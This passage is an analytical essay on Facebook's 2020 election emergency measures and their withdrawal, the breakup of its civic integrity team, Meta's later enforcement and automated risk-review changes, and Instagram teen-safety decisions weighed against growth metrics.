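One measure gave more weight to Facebook's secret "news ecosystem quality" (NEQ) score, which rated publishers using signals about the quality of their journalism and normally had little influence on ranking. In October, Zuckerberg held the measure back because he worried about changing people's news sources just before the vote. Days after the vote, staff showed him that misleading stories about discarded ballots were among the most popular news on the site, and he agreed to the change. Roose and colleagues reported that CNN, The New York Times and NPR became more visible, and the partisan pages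 Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

Facebook also let its software remove posts at lower confidence than usual, before any employee had looked at them, and limited the reach of live videos that seemed to be about the election, according to Rosen in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. Acting at lower confidence raises recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the software finds, but lowers precision, the share of flagged posts that break a rule. One employee wrote that Facebook normally took automatic action on hate speech at 95% precision, which gave a recall of about 1%. Reaching 10% recall would have meant precision below 25%.

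Suppose users post 10,000 pieces of hate speech. At the normal setting, the software would catch 100 of them and about 5 harmless posts. At the looser setting, it would catch 1,000 of them and more than 3,000 harmless posts.

Wrongly demoting a harmless post does less damage than deleting it, so Facebook's staff designed a demotion proportional to the software's confidence. If a post had a 10% chance of being hate speech, Facebook demoted it by 10%. The January 6 Committee's staff found that Zuckerberg at first limited this measure because of its effect on MSI. He later allowed the full version, but only for emergencies.

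Groups needed a different kind of brake. Facebook's software struggled to tell whether a group was political until it was two or three weeks old, and by then it could be enormous. In August 2020, data scientists told executives that about 70 of the 100 most active political groups in the United States were unfit to recommend, because of problems such as hate, misinformation and harassment, according to Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul*. Facebook then stopped recommending political groups, as well as any group less than 21 days old. It also:

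- capped the invitations that one person could send at 100 a day, when the earlier limit may have been as high as 2,250
- stopped showing previews of a group's posts to people who had not yet joined
- froze comment threads that repeatedly set off its filters for hate speech and violence.

According to Red River Radio (2021), the company also designated the United States a "high risk location" so it could delete harmful posts more aggressively.

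Staff had developed similar measures for other countries. Facebook's leaked Big Levers plan included three measures for crises: the reshare demotion, the removal of downstream MSI, and a way of slowing posts that moved quickly from one reshare to the next. The team had already used the reshare demotion in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and seen inflammatory content fall. A colleague asked whether the supporting evidence, which came from American data, would apply in countries at risk of violence. The reply cited those two launches and some analysis from India and Indonesia, and said the new test would give firmer figures.

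Even so, the team planned to judge these changes partly by their effect on MSI and sessions. A company might reasonably want to know how an emergency setting affects its product, and measuring lost engagement doesn't mean letting it block the change. But the plan suggests that staff expected to discuss lost engagement even when proposing emergency measures for countries close to violence.

### From October to January

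The committee's list gives these dates for some of the main measures:

| Measure | Switched on | After the vote | On and after January 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional demotion of likely incitement to violence | October 26–29 | Off by December 3 | Restored until late January |
| Slowing links to unfamiliar websites | October 9 | Off by December 10 | No restoration listed |
| Freezing comments in groups with much hate or incitement | Late October | Off December 1 | Restored until January 29 |
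| Cap of 100 group invitations a day | Mid-October | Off December 16 | Restored, later withdrawn again |
| Demoting people who repeatedly shared misinformation | November 5 | Off by December 3 | Restored January 14–29 |
| More weight for NEQ scores in the feed | November 7 | Off by December 10 | Restored January 13 to February 16 |
| Demoting likely hate speech at 50% confidence | November 5 | Kept from December 9, at 70% confidence | Back to 50% on January 6; a version became permanent |
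| No recommendations for political groups | October 20 | Stayed on | Became permanent |

Facebook began withdrawing the measures before December. On November 5, Zuckerberg approved extra restrictions on groups with a history of bad behavior because staff feared political bloodshed. When no violence over the ballot counting followed in the next few days, Facebook started loosening some of its limits on groups, Horwitz reported.

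Violent incitement on the platform had risen by as much as 45% after the vote, by one count. Once it fell back to its earlier level, Facebook set December 8 as the target date for withdrawing the measures. It reduced several in steps, taking the NEQ change to 75%, 50% and 25% before ending it. It also extended some measures against incitement more than once, because incitement was still common in comments. Facebook withdrew at least 34 of the 63 measures. The Associated Press (2021) had put the number at up to 22, based on a spreadsheet among Haugen's documents.

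Three measures ended early by mistake. One froze comments in groups with a lot of hate speech, another automatically turned off comments on threads with a lot of incitement, and the third stopped groups from adopting names that denied the election result. An employee pointed out the error on December 8. Facebook left the measures off, on the grounds that they were "not likely to be obvious" and that restoring them was not "worth the risk".

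One measure also failed while it was officially still in place. Facebook had promised, including under oath to Congress, that it would stop recommending political groups. On January 19, 2021, journalists revealed that it was still recommending some, including groups where users had advocated storming the Capitol. According to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021), a Facebook team began investigating the "leakage" that day, and the issue reached Zuckerberg.

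Rioters began entering the Capitol just after 2 p.m. on January 6. Facebook managers approved several more measures at emergency meetings later that day, Fortune (2021) reported. Users were reporting posts for incitement at about seven times the hourly rate of the previous week, according to an internal document described in Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Over the next several days, Facebook restored more of the December settings and added new restrictions. On January 11, it began removing posts containing the phrase "Stop the Steal". It also put about 8,500 users it considered risky into a read-only mode that stopped them from creating groups, events or live broadcasts.

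### Stop the Steal grew while the brakes were on

"Stop the Steal" was the slogan of the movement that falsely claimed Trump had won. The movement's first Facebook group appeared right after the election and gained 361,292 members in 22 hours and 23 minutes, even though the cap on invitations was already in force and Facebook's algorithms had not promoted the group. Facebook removed it on November 5. The emergency measures may have slowed its growth. According to a later internal assessment, the cap stopped about 400 people from sending further invitations to the group on November 4 and 250 the next day.

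A Facebook task force examined the failure in an internal report, which Haugen dated to March 2021. BuzzFeed News published the text after many employees lost access to it. Facebook said the employees who wrote the report had shared it with the whole company by accident and had restricted it themselves. Invitations brought in 67% of the people who joined Stop the Steal groups, and 0.3% of the inviters sent 30% of the invitations. The largest group had 137 of these "super-inviters", each with more than 500 invitees, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups. While the movement was growing, staff added an hourly limit on inviting new friends to some new groups. The task force concluded that all of these limits had worked "only to a certain extent".

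They put more blame on how Facebook enforced its rules. Staff assessed groups and pages one at a time and removed only those that had broken enough rules. Staff did not yet see the groups as one movement, although its members overlapped with militias that Facebook had already banned. The company also had no rule against false claims that an election was illegitimate, so moderators had to wait until a group had broken enough other rules. In November, Facebook acted against only 43 of the 321 Stop the Steal groups it had identified. The December withdrawal of break-glass measures did not cause these problems, and keeping every measure on would not have created a rule against such claims.

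After the riot, staff used emergency measures more precisely against the Patriot Party, a movement that grew out of Stop the Steal. When Facebook shut down a group and many of its members moved to another, staff temporarily limited what that group could do. The Patriot Party stayed smaller than Stop the Steal, and the task force gave much of the credit to lessons from the earlier movement. Another explanation in the same report is that many of Stop the Steal's leaders didn't want to be seen abandoning the Republican Party.

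### Did Facebook want its growth back?

When Haugen testified to the Senate on October 5, 2021, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked her whether Facebook had turned the safeguards off because they were reducing its profits. According to the U.S. Senate record, Haugen replied that the company had changed its settings before the election because it knew they were dangerous, then restored the old ones because "they wanted that growth back". She rejected the argument that the safeguards threatened free speech, because in her view they only changed how fast things spread. That is a fair description of a cap on invitations but a poor one of automatic removal at low confidence, which deletes what people have written.

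Rosen answered that Facebook had planned its election work to last through the inauguration. The company had responded to specific signals, such as spikes in posts reported by users, and had turned some measures off "responsibly and gradually" as those signals returned to their previous levels. Many others had stayed on until Inauguration Day. He called it absurd to blame the riot on one item in a long list of precautions, and said that responsibility lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them.

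The internal record supports much of this. Facebook did reduce several measures in steps, extend some when incitement persisted, and keep others. Roose and colleagues reported that when employees asked in November 2020 whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, Rosen said there had "never been a plan to make these permanent". He said this before the riot gave him a reason to defend the decision.

The evidence supports other parts of his reply less well. He wrote that the company still had many of the measures in place more than a month after news organizations called the election. They called it on November 7, and the proportional demotion of likely incitement was gone by December 3, less than a month later. His claim about "many" measures could still be true, since up to 29 of the 63 may have remained. But the three that Facebook ended by accident and chose not to restore do not fit his description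 of a responsible and gradual withdrawal.

Some evidence also supports Haugen's explanation, though most of it comes from before or after December. Zuckerberg's early limits on proportional demotion were about MSI. When staff proposed restricting groups that summer, managers asked about the effect on growth. Haugen attended a launch review that covered aggressive action against newly created groups, and she told the January 6 Committee that the idea was rejected there because it would slightly slow the growth of groups. Facebook later accepted slower growth for the election period by no longer recommending new groups. In February 2021, the company's Growth team "urgently" asked for every emergency measure on groups to be ended because of the harm to growth.

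According to an assessment from the same month, the invitation cap had reduced accepted invitations by 16% to 29%, the number of people joining groups by 3% to 5%, and the number of groups active each day by 1% to 2%. The cap had no statistically significant effect on the later metrics that the assessment's authors cared about most, which they did not name. Facebook nevertheless decided to use the cap only in emergencies.

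The January 6 Committee's staff wrote that Facebook had also lifted the cap in December because of its effect on growth. If so, this would be the clearest case in Haugen's favor. But the figures they quote date from February, and Facebook told them it made the assessment nearly two months after lifting the cap. The company may have had earlier figures, or may have expected the cap to hurt growth. The staff's draft quotes no December message in which anyone gave growth as the reason.

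Elsewhere the same staff argued that Facebook failed to control Stop the Steal more because it feared angering Republicans than because it pursued engagement. They had plenty of evidence of political caution. In November 2020, for example, Joel Kaplan warned colleagues against promising to fact-check Trump once he left office, because the penalties would greatly reduce the reach of the Republican Party's leader. But this evidence is mostly about rules and exceptions for prominent conservatives, and it doesn't explain why a cap on invitations ended on December 16 instead of January 20.

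Showing that the withdrawal contributed to the riot is even harder. Brian Fishman, who directed Facebook's policy on dangerous organizations, had wanted tougher action against Stop the Steal. But according to The Washington Post, he told the committee that he did not believe broader action would have prevented the violence, and that it would have removed much of the conservative movement from the platform. His is only one informed opinion, but the first Stop the Steal group did become huge while the emergency settings were on, and Trump and cable television were spreading the same claims.

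### Who decides when an emergency is over?

Zuckerberg personally approved emergency measures in November and their return in January. No published document identifies who chose December 8 as the target for ending them, or explains the date. December 8 was also the "safe harbor" deadline for states to settle their election results, and YouTube began banning new claims of election fraud the next day. Facebook may also have based its timing on that deadline, but this is a guess.

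Staff debated the measures one at a time, and senior leaders handled at least one request to extend them. Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked the company to keep its protections until January 5, when runoff elections in Georgia would decide control of the Senate. On December 3, Facebook's leaders held that emergency "break-glass" measures were for national events that threatened to overwhelm the company's normal systems, and that a state election did not qualify. This test concerned Facebook's capacity to enforce its rules, which is a narrower issue than the danger to the public.

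The signal Facebook used, incitement on the platform, had similar limits. It was a reasonable guide to what was happening that week but a poor guide to what might happen before the inauguration. On December 7, the company's security staff judged that the protests were losing momentum. Facebook lifted the invitation cap on December 16, and three days later Trump called his supporters to Washington for January 6.

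The company also chose not to study the false claims behind the protests closely. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the civic integrity team, later wrote that he had proposed a working group to do so. He said Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action".

A fall in incitement could not show that Facebook no longer needed the measures, because incitement would also fall if the measures were working. The company could have tested this by first removing them for a random group of users and comparing that group with everyone else. The committee's staff describe no such comparison.

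Facebook had a respectable reason to make normal settings the default. It told the committee that it had accepted a high risk of false positives only for the election period, and wrongly removing or demoting posts disrupts real conversations. This is a strong argument against keeping automatic deletion at low precision, but a much weaker one against keeping the invitation cap, which limited only people who wanted to invite more than 100 others in a day and did not require software to judge what anyone had said.

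Because the measures were temporary by default, staff had to make a case for keeping one but not for ending it. The team that had designed them was in a poor position to make that case after Rosen announced its breakup on December 2.

Facebook could weaken a measure instead of ending it. In November it had begun demoting posts when its software was at least 50% confident that they were hate speech. In December it raised the threshold to 70%, which reduced mistakes while keeping some of the protection. John Hegeman, the head of News Feed, wanted to make permanent another measure that slowed links to unfamiliar websites, but Facebook ended it on December 10.

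## What happened to Facebook's civic integrity team?

Facebook broke up its civic integrity team on December 2, 2020, a month after the election, and moved the team's roughly 300 people into a larger safety organization under Guy Rosen. Facebook says other units took over the work. Former members say the work lost its leader and its standing, and the internal record supports part of their account.

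### A team with its own mission

Facebook built up the team after the 2016 election, when critics pointed out that sites in Macedonia had been making money by spreading false political stories on the platform. For a while, integrity staff could hire almost as they liked. In the interview *Broken Code* (Hendrix, 2023), the journalist Jeff Horwitz said that scandals over Russian interference and user data had pulled down an internal metric called "Cares About You", and that executives began to see the problem as a threat to the company's existence. Frances Haugen, who joined the team in 2019, told the January 6 Committee she had once heard in a meeting that its budget came out of money for antitrust matters, because a botched 2020 election might get Facebook broken up. She said she had no document to confirm this.

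Samidh Chakrabarti led the team. Product teams had goals such as more comments or sessions, while civic integrity's mission was to "strengthen societies by ensuring our platforms are safe and trusted for civic engagement". In February 2020 the team had three divisions. One built shared tools, such as software for finding accounts that act together. Another worked on particular problems, and the third ran the war rooms that Facebook opened for big elections. The team held its own two-hour launch review every Thursday, where staff also presented half-finished projects.

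The difference in goals had practical effects. According to Horwitz, Facebook didn't have working hate speech classifiers to serve as guardrails on growth experiments until late 2019. When staff put them in place, they found that six months of growth work had unintentionally been undoing the integrity teams' changes to ranking.

The civic integrity team also gave its superiors a lot of bad news. In the fall of 2019 it charted how ready Facebook was for foreseeable problems in the coming election, and the results were so poor that it used two shades of red. According to the January 6 Committee's staff, in early 2020 Facebook staff rated the risk from deceptive domestic networks as "very high" because the company "was doing nothing to address it". Even with permission to tackle the problem, they expected to reduce the risk only to "high".

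The team was unpopular. Public Policy had final approval over its work and often clashed with it. The Wall Street Journal quotes Sahar Massachi describing Katie Harbath, who worked for Joel Kaplan in the policy department, as "the face of the people who told us 'no'". Some of Facebook's other integrity teams also disliked the team. In an email to John Hegeman, the head of News Feed, Rosen acknowledged the "rocky relationship" between their teams.

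Rosen also wrote in a performance review that Chakrabarti would need "zero drama" in his dealings with other departments to meet expectations. Chakrabarti took this as a veiled warning against dissent, and said Rosen had used the same tactic on others. Complaints about the team came from several sources, so Rosen may have just wanted Chakrabarti to be easier to work with. But part of Chakrabarti's job was to object to other departments' plans, and his rating now depended on how well he got along with them.

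### The December reorganization

Rosen's announcement divided the team's work among three groups. One would deal with long-term responses to deceptive accounts and other harms, a second would build tools, and a third would monitor the platform and respond to what it found. The Information, which first reported the change, wrote that the staff would join an organization called Central Integrity and that Chakrabarti was expected to look for a new role after taking leave. Several team members left Facebook around the same time. The company told the committee that it wanted to make its integrity work more efficient and apply elsewhere what the civic integrity team had learned.

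Haugen gave a harsher explanation, telling CBS News in *Whistleblower* that management's message was, in effect, that Facebook had got through the election without riots and could now get rid of the team. Documents held by the committee undercut this. Leaders had been discussing the reorganization since the summer, and Chakrabarti had commented on drafts, so the idea predated the election. The timing is harder to defend, because Rosen announced the change while Trump was still disputing the result and Facebook was withdrawing the emergency measures that the team had helped build.

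TIME concluded in 2021 that the breakup made it harder for Facebook to respond to the Capitol riot. The passage is quoted in *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a list of complaints by the campaign group Accountable Tech. According to *Whistleblower to Senate*, Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, called the idea that it had contributed to the riot "ludicrous".

The best evidence for TIME's conclusion is Haugen's account of who could declare a crisis. She told the committee that Chakrabarti would have decided when to open a war room, and that she didn't know who had this power after he lost the team, though she guessed it was Rosen. Facebook had also scheduled performance reviews for the week of January 4, when many employees shut themselves away to write reviews of their colleagues. A later note from the crisis staff referred to "an unexpected 3 weeks" in a war room, which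 Haugen took to mean that nobody had been watching the situation in late December.

She may have been wrong, since a mid-level employee would not necessarily know what her superiors had arranged. Some crisis staff were at work from January 4, apparently for the Georgia runoffs. On January 5, Brian Fishman, who ran the policy on dangerous organizations, asked for a crisis center to be ready the next day. So Facebook did prepare, but late, and at the request of someone outside the old civic integrity team.

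The breakup did not cause every failure that followed the election. Horwitz says that Mark Zuckerberg personally ordered staff to stop studying false claims of a stolen election as soon as news organizations called the result. If so, the team lost this part of its job almost a month before the breakup. Horwitz calls the company "deliberately blind", which is a little too strong, because the committee's staff found that employees kept counting views of the most popular false claims for "situational awareness".

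To Haugen, dissolving the team mainly meant losing protection. In a conversation transcribed by Hendrix (2022), *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, she argued that a large organization changes only if its leaders choose a group to go first and shield it from everyone else. After December she had a new boss and spent months rebuilding her credibility in a part of the company that spoke "a different language". She had contacted Horwitz on the day the team was dissolved. Chakrabarti returned from leave in January 2021 (the committee's draft says 2020, which must be an error) and sent human resources a complaint that Rosen was "prioritizing PR Risk over social harm". He left Facebook that fall.

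### Central or embedded?

Companies can keep safety staff in one central team or place them inside the teams that build products. AI labs have faced the same choice, and some have dissolved central safety teams of their own. The two arrangements typically differ as follows:

| | Central team | Staff inside product teams |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets their goals | The head of safety | The head of the product, who also has growth targets |
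| Who reviews their performance | Safety managers | Product managers, who need launches |
| Whom they can appeal to | The head of safety, then the chief executive | Usually the same head of product first |
| What it does well | Compares harms across products, runs crises, raises problems that no product team owns | Knows the code, catches problems while a design is still cheap to change |

Embedding has advantages over a central team, which often sees a feature late, when rejecting it would waste months of someone else's work. A central team can also misjudge what is practical. The 2019 guardrails also show the value of putting safety measurements inside the growth teams' experiments.

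The drawback is that embedded staff who want to delay a launch must ask the person who wants it to go ahead and who decides their performance rating. They may also have no reason to work on a harm that crosses several products. For example, Haugen said that Facebook had known for about four years that misinformation was being aimed at narrow groups, such as police officers or environmental activists, but that nobody worked on the problem until October 2019, when the company found a Russian operation doing this.

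The real cases don't fit the table neatly. Facebook moved most of the civic staff into Central Integrity, which was also a central organization, so they did not all end up reporting to product managers. But they lost a team devoted to elections and politics, with a leader who argued for that subject alone. Even before the breakup, the team had less independence than a central team is supposed to have, because Public Policy had final approval and Rosen had set a "zero drama" condition. Three years earlier, the News Feed integrity team, which worked on a single product, had taken Sparing Sharing to Zuckerberg and got a fifth of what it wanted. Under both arrangements, Zuckerberg could overrule any decision the safety staff made.

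### From 300 people to 60?

In June 2022, The New York Times reported that more than 300 people had worked on Facebook's 2020 election team and that about 60 now focused mainly on elections. Accountable Tech called this an 80% cut, a figure Meta disputed. According to the excerpt in Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*, the 300 came "from across" the company, while the 60 left out people who divided their time between elections and other projects. The comparison is therefore shaky, because the 300 may include many part-time contributors. The Information's count is a separate figure that covered the whole civic integrity unit.

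Meta's spokesman, Tom Reynolds, said that hundreds of employees from 40 other teams would help monitor the 2022 midterms. WHYY's *Meta mum on election misinformation efforts as midterms loom* reported that he would not say how many people would work on them full time. That number was needed to settle the argument. Reynolds also said that election work was now part of the company's normal operations. Facebook had made much the same case for breaking up the civic integrity team.

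Between 2018 and 2020, Facebook published more than 30 statements about its work against US election misinformation. By August 2022, it had released a one-page plan for that year's election. Employees quoted by Accountable Tech said Zuckerberg had stopped meeting weekly with election staff, who now met with Clegg. Chakrabarti noted that the plan mentioned no temporary ranking changes, an omission he thought mattered more than any particular content rule.

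A month later Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, a group of about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others. ADN America's *Facebook parent Meta closes team that monitors downsides to its products* (2022) describes how they advised product teams on possible harms before a launch and consulted outside experts. They advised against letting Facebook Dating users filter people by race, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*. It was a central team that worked closely with product teams, but no one has reported that it could stop a launch. Taylor (2022) noted that Meta's share price was falling and it was cutting costs, so the closure may be weak evidence of what executives thought of the team's advice.

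David Evan Harris worked on civic integrity and later on Responsible AI, another of Meta's safety teams, between 2018 and 2023. "Today, those teams do not exist", he told senators in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024). He thought that a company that restrains itself loses ground to one that doesn't, so reorganizing the teams would not have solved the problem. He blamed Facebook's 2018 retreat from viral video for giving TikTok an opening, though TikTok's rise surely had other causes. Harris now works for stronger regulation, but he witnessed the disappearance of both teams firsthand.

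### Fewer mistakes, less enforcement

In January 2025, Meta also reduced its safety staff's duties. It ended its US fact-checking program in favor of notes written by users, and it dropped some restrictions on criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people. Its software would now look for severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and Meta would act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. Platformer suggested in *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* that this last change might be the most important. Kaplan, who had opposed several of the integrity teams' proposals, had just replaced Clegg, and Meta was moving its US content reviewers out of California, Fortune (2025) reported.

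Zuckerberg justified the change by citing wrongly deleted posts. In a video transcribed by Tech Policy Press, he said that Meta's filters took down too much and that the company would now require much higher confidence before removing anything, the reverse of its 2020 emergency settings. He acknowledged that this meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. Meta was making millions of removals a day, so errors at that rate would have affected many people, and a fair judgment of the change has to take them into account.

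In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while violations remained rare. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, a relative increase of roughly 30% to 50%, though both shares were still tiny. Meta attributed the increase in violent and graphic content partly to its efforts to avoid enforcement mistakes.

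The fall in mistakes doesn't show that Meta's software became more accurate, because a company can halve its mistakes just by removing half as many posts. Suppose that Meta used to remove 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it now removes 500 at the same error rate, it makes only 75 mistakes, but 425 more posts that break the rules stay up. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how many correct removals Meta gave up for each mistake it avoided. The prevalence figures are a poor substitute because Meta had also narrowed its rules, so some posts that used to count as violations no longer did.

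According to Prospect (2025), Meta told the European Union in 2024 that a cross-functional team of more than 1,000 people worked on its safety requirements there. The company could evidently still assemble a large safety staff when European law required it to explain its risks.

### Automated reviews and the 2026 midterms

The Public's Radio reported in 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of new features. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of conditions to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complicated issues. Internal documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including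 risks to young people and the spread of violent content and falsehoods.

Most changes to an app are trivial, and making engineers wait weeks for a human to approve a new button protects nobody. But it is hard to decide which changes are trivial. If that decision depends on a form the product team fills in, the people who want to launch the feature supply the evidence on whether it needs a closer look. An assessor on another team might have asked about something the form left out.

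The November 2026 midterms were the first national elections in the United States after these changes. Monika Bickert, who had long overseen how Meta wrote and enforced its content rules, announced in March that she would leave in August to teach at Harvard Law School. Reuters reported in *Meta's longtime content policy chief Bickert leaving to teach at Harvard* (2026) that she was planning the handover with Kevin Martin, the head of Meta's global policy team. The policy department, whose influence integrity staff had complained about in 2020, was therefore managing the succession in the last months before the vote.

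## Did the same happen with teenagers, advertising and other companies?

Staff at Instagram, which Meta also owns, lost a similar argument over teenagers' accounts. In August 2020, five departments wanted to make those accounts private by default, and only the growth team objected. Instagram did not extend the protection to all its teenage users until late 2024. Reuters reported that Meta also limited how much revenue the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could cost the company. Twitter, TikTok and YouTube also withdrew, weakened or refused safety measures, but all four companies launched others that put growth at risk.

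### Five departments against one

Anyone can follow a public Instagram account, but the owner of a private one approves each follower. In 2019, strangers could still tag, mention and message teenagers who had private accounts. The proposal that staff called "private by default" therefore aimed both to start teenagers with a private account and to limit how strangers could contact them.

The fullest account comes from school districts suing Meta. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes internal documents and sworn depositions. These quotations are evidence, but the lawyers' interpretation of them is an allegation.

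In the fall of 2019, a Meta researcher interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles, and almost all thought that young and new users should start with private settings. The researcher recommended private settings by default for every teenager, with tags, mentions and group messages limited to people they were connected to. Meta asked its growth team what effect this would have. Someone replied that it would "likely smash engagement".

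A second study in March 2020 compared a private default with a setting that teenagers could turn on themselves. The optional setting carried "less risk to engagement metrics". The growth team forecast that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year with a private default, according to deposition testimony. In April the researchers learned that there would be no new default. They then published an internal note supporting the decision, arguing that limiting contact would stop new users from forming good connections with people they didn't know.

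That is a real benefit of a social network, but the researchers do not seem to have reached the conclusion freely. One document contains the instruction "give us a story that frames our decision that we've already made". One of the researchers wrote privately that Meta should "man up and default people".

Meta also estimated the benefit at 5.4 million fewer unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages, according to a slide deck and deposition testimony. If both forecasts were right, Instagram would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions in a year for each monthly teenage user it lost. The districts' lawyers multiply the daily figure by 365 and claim that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". They assume that the daily number stayed constant and that an adult was responsible every time, although teenagers can also send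 unwanted messages.

Meta has disputed a different estimate, from 2020, of 500,000 inappropriate interactions with children a day. Meta says in *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* that its method at the time was deliberately broad and counted many harmless exchanges. The same could be true of the 5.4 million figure, but Meta's statement does not address it.

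The proposal came back in August 2020. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams recommended "Launch Now", arguing that the change would make teenagers safer and that parents and regulators expected it. The growth team recommended "Don't Launch (Now)" because it expected the change to leave daily teenage use 2.2% lower in five years. Meta did not launch. One internal message explained that "the growth impact was too high", and another said that the company had scrapped the idea "due to growth concerns".

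This evidence is clearer than the evidence for most of the disputes over Facebook's feed, because the documents record who was on each side, how large the expected loss was and the reason for the result. Public Policy, which had blocked several changes to the feed, was on the safety side this time.

### A partial launch, then a full one

In March 2021 Instagram announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who didn't follow them. Later that year it introduced private accounts for new users under 16. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that these accounts were not truly private by default. New users saw a screen that asked whether they wanted a public or private account, with "private" already selected. She said Meta knew this would produce fewer private accounts and chose it because of growth. Existing teenage users got only a notification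 encouraging them to switch.

The block on messages also had gaps. In February 2022, staff found that half of the message requests reaching teenagers still came from adults. For example, the software did not block senders who had never stated their age or whose age it couldn't predict.

One employee complained that the 2021 version had a "terrible impact on teen engagement" and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". The districts' lawyers quote this as evidence that Meta mainly wanted to impress regulators, but it also counts against the forecast that 5.4 million interactions a day would be avoided. The weakened version may have done little even though the full one would have worked, or the forecast may have been too optimistic. We would need results from a proper A/B test of the full default to know which.

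In September 2024, Meta announced Teen Accounts, which made private accounts the default for all teenagers. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) cites this as one of "countless decisions" the company made even though they could hurt engagement and growth. It reports that teenagers placed in the new accounts received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight. Meta did eventually put safety ahead of growth, but five years after the researcher's recommendation, when it was already facing lawsuits from dozens of states.

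The company also reports that 97% of Americans aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions. That shows how much a default matters, but it doesn't measure approval, because users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions.

### Tools that almost nobody turned on

Instagram often launched protections as options that teenagers had to find and turn on. "Take a Break", for example, reminded users who had been scrolling for a while to stop. According to the districts' brief, the team could not test it as a default for new teenage users in 2021, because leaders feared that removing a safety feature later would look bad. Instagram launched it as an option, and 0.45% of users adopted it.

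The announcement gave a much better impression by saying that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. If 1% of users turn on a feature and 90% of them keep it on, only 0.9% of users have it. SBS reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted in court that Meta had not disclosed the low adoption rate, which was then 1% or 2% of accounts.

George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, told the same jury that his team had wanted the reminders on by default for younger teenagers. He said they did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). Mosseri objected to judging Instagram by one feature out of many, and pointed out that the reminders had become a default in 2024.

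The districts' documents also weaken Project Daisy, the hidden-likes experiment, as evidence that Meta would put safety before engagement. Instagram launched it in 2021, but only as a setting that users had to turn on, and just 0.72% did. In tests, hiding likes had reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. It had also made users less likely to feel worse about themselves, and one employee called it a "rare case" of a change that could improve well-being for almost everyone.

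### Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery

Some Instagram filters reshape a user's face in ways that otherwise require surgery. Meta temporarily banned them in October 2019 and consulted 18 outside experts. A large majority recommended keeping the ban because of the filters' known effects on body image and mental health. A literature review by Meta staff linked editing selfies to body dissatisfaction and eating disorders.

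Mark Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020. Users could make and share the filters, but Instagram would not promote them in its gallery of effects. An internal document listed "competitiveness/growth" among key considerations and predicted that any restriction would reduce engagement if people went elsewhere. A witness testified that a ban "would have felt like a competitive loss". A senior executive wrote to Zuckerberg that she would support the decision but thought it was wrong. She said one of her teenage daughters had been hospitalized twice, partly because of body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on imagined or minor flaws in their appearance.

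Growth was one consideration among several, and the quotations don't show how much weight Zuckerberg gave it. The states' 2023 complaint against Meta quoted him as saying there was demand for the filters and he had seen no data showing harm. The experts and the literature review offered evidence of harm, though not from an experiment on Instagram's users. So the two sides partly disagreed about how much proof a restriction needed. Meta now says it had a policy of blocking teenagers from cosmetic-surgery filters before the 2026 settlement.

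### Arturo Béjar's testimony

Arturo Béjar was a Facebook engineering director until 2015 and later returned as a consultant on Instagram's well-being work. In August 2026 he testified for the states that executives knew about harm to children but did not hurry to stop it, and that Zuckerberg had created "a false and misleading impression" of the company's commitment to young people. *Whistleblower Says Mark Zuckerberg Is Only Pretending to Care About Child Safety* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarizes The Guardian's coverage, reports that Béjar described a "don't ask, don't tell" policy on keeping children safe. In his earlier deposition, he used the phrase more narrowly, for how Meta dealt with Instagram users under 13 between 2012 and 2015.

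Béjar can speak with authority about what he saw and the warnings he gave, but less so about what Zuckerberg intended. Meta's own research gives his concerns some support. In an internal survey from July 2021, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Nearly one in five users of that age told Meta they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, according to Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026).

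Mosseri replied in a deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". People do misremember and misread questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But Meta can't reasonably dismiss surveys only when the results are bad. Facebook relied on a survey when it set the points for MSI, and Meta cites a survey of parents as evidence that Teen Accounts are helpful.

Meta says it is "factually incorrect" that its leaders ignored warnings. It says they had to weigh speech and the risk of unintended consequences, and that it invested more than $30 billion in safety and security over the last decade. It also argues that failing to protect teenagers would hurt its business, because they would leave and their parents would stop them from using the apps. That may be true over several years, but it does not explain the recorded reason for rejecting private accounts in 2020.

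### The settlement of August 2026

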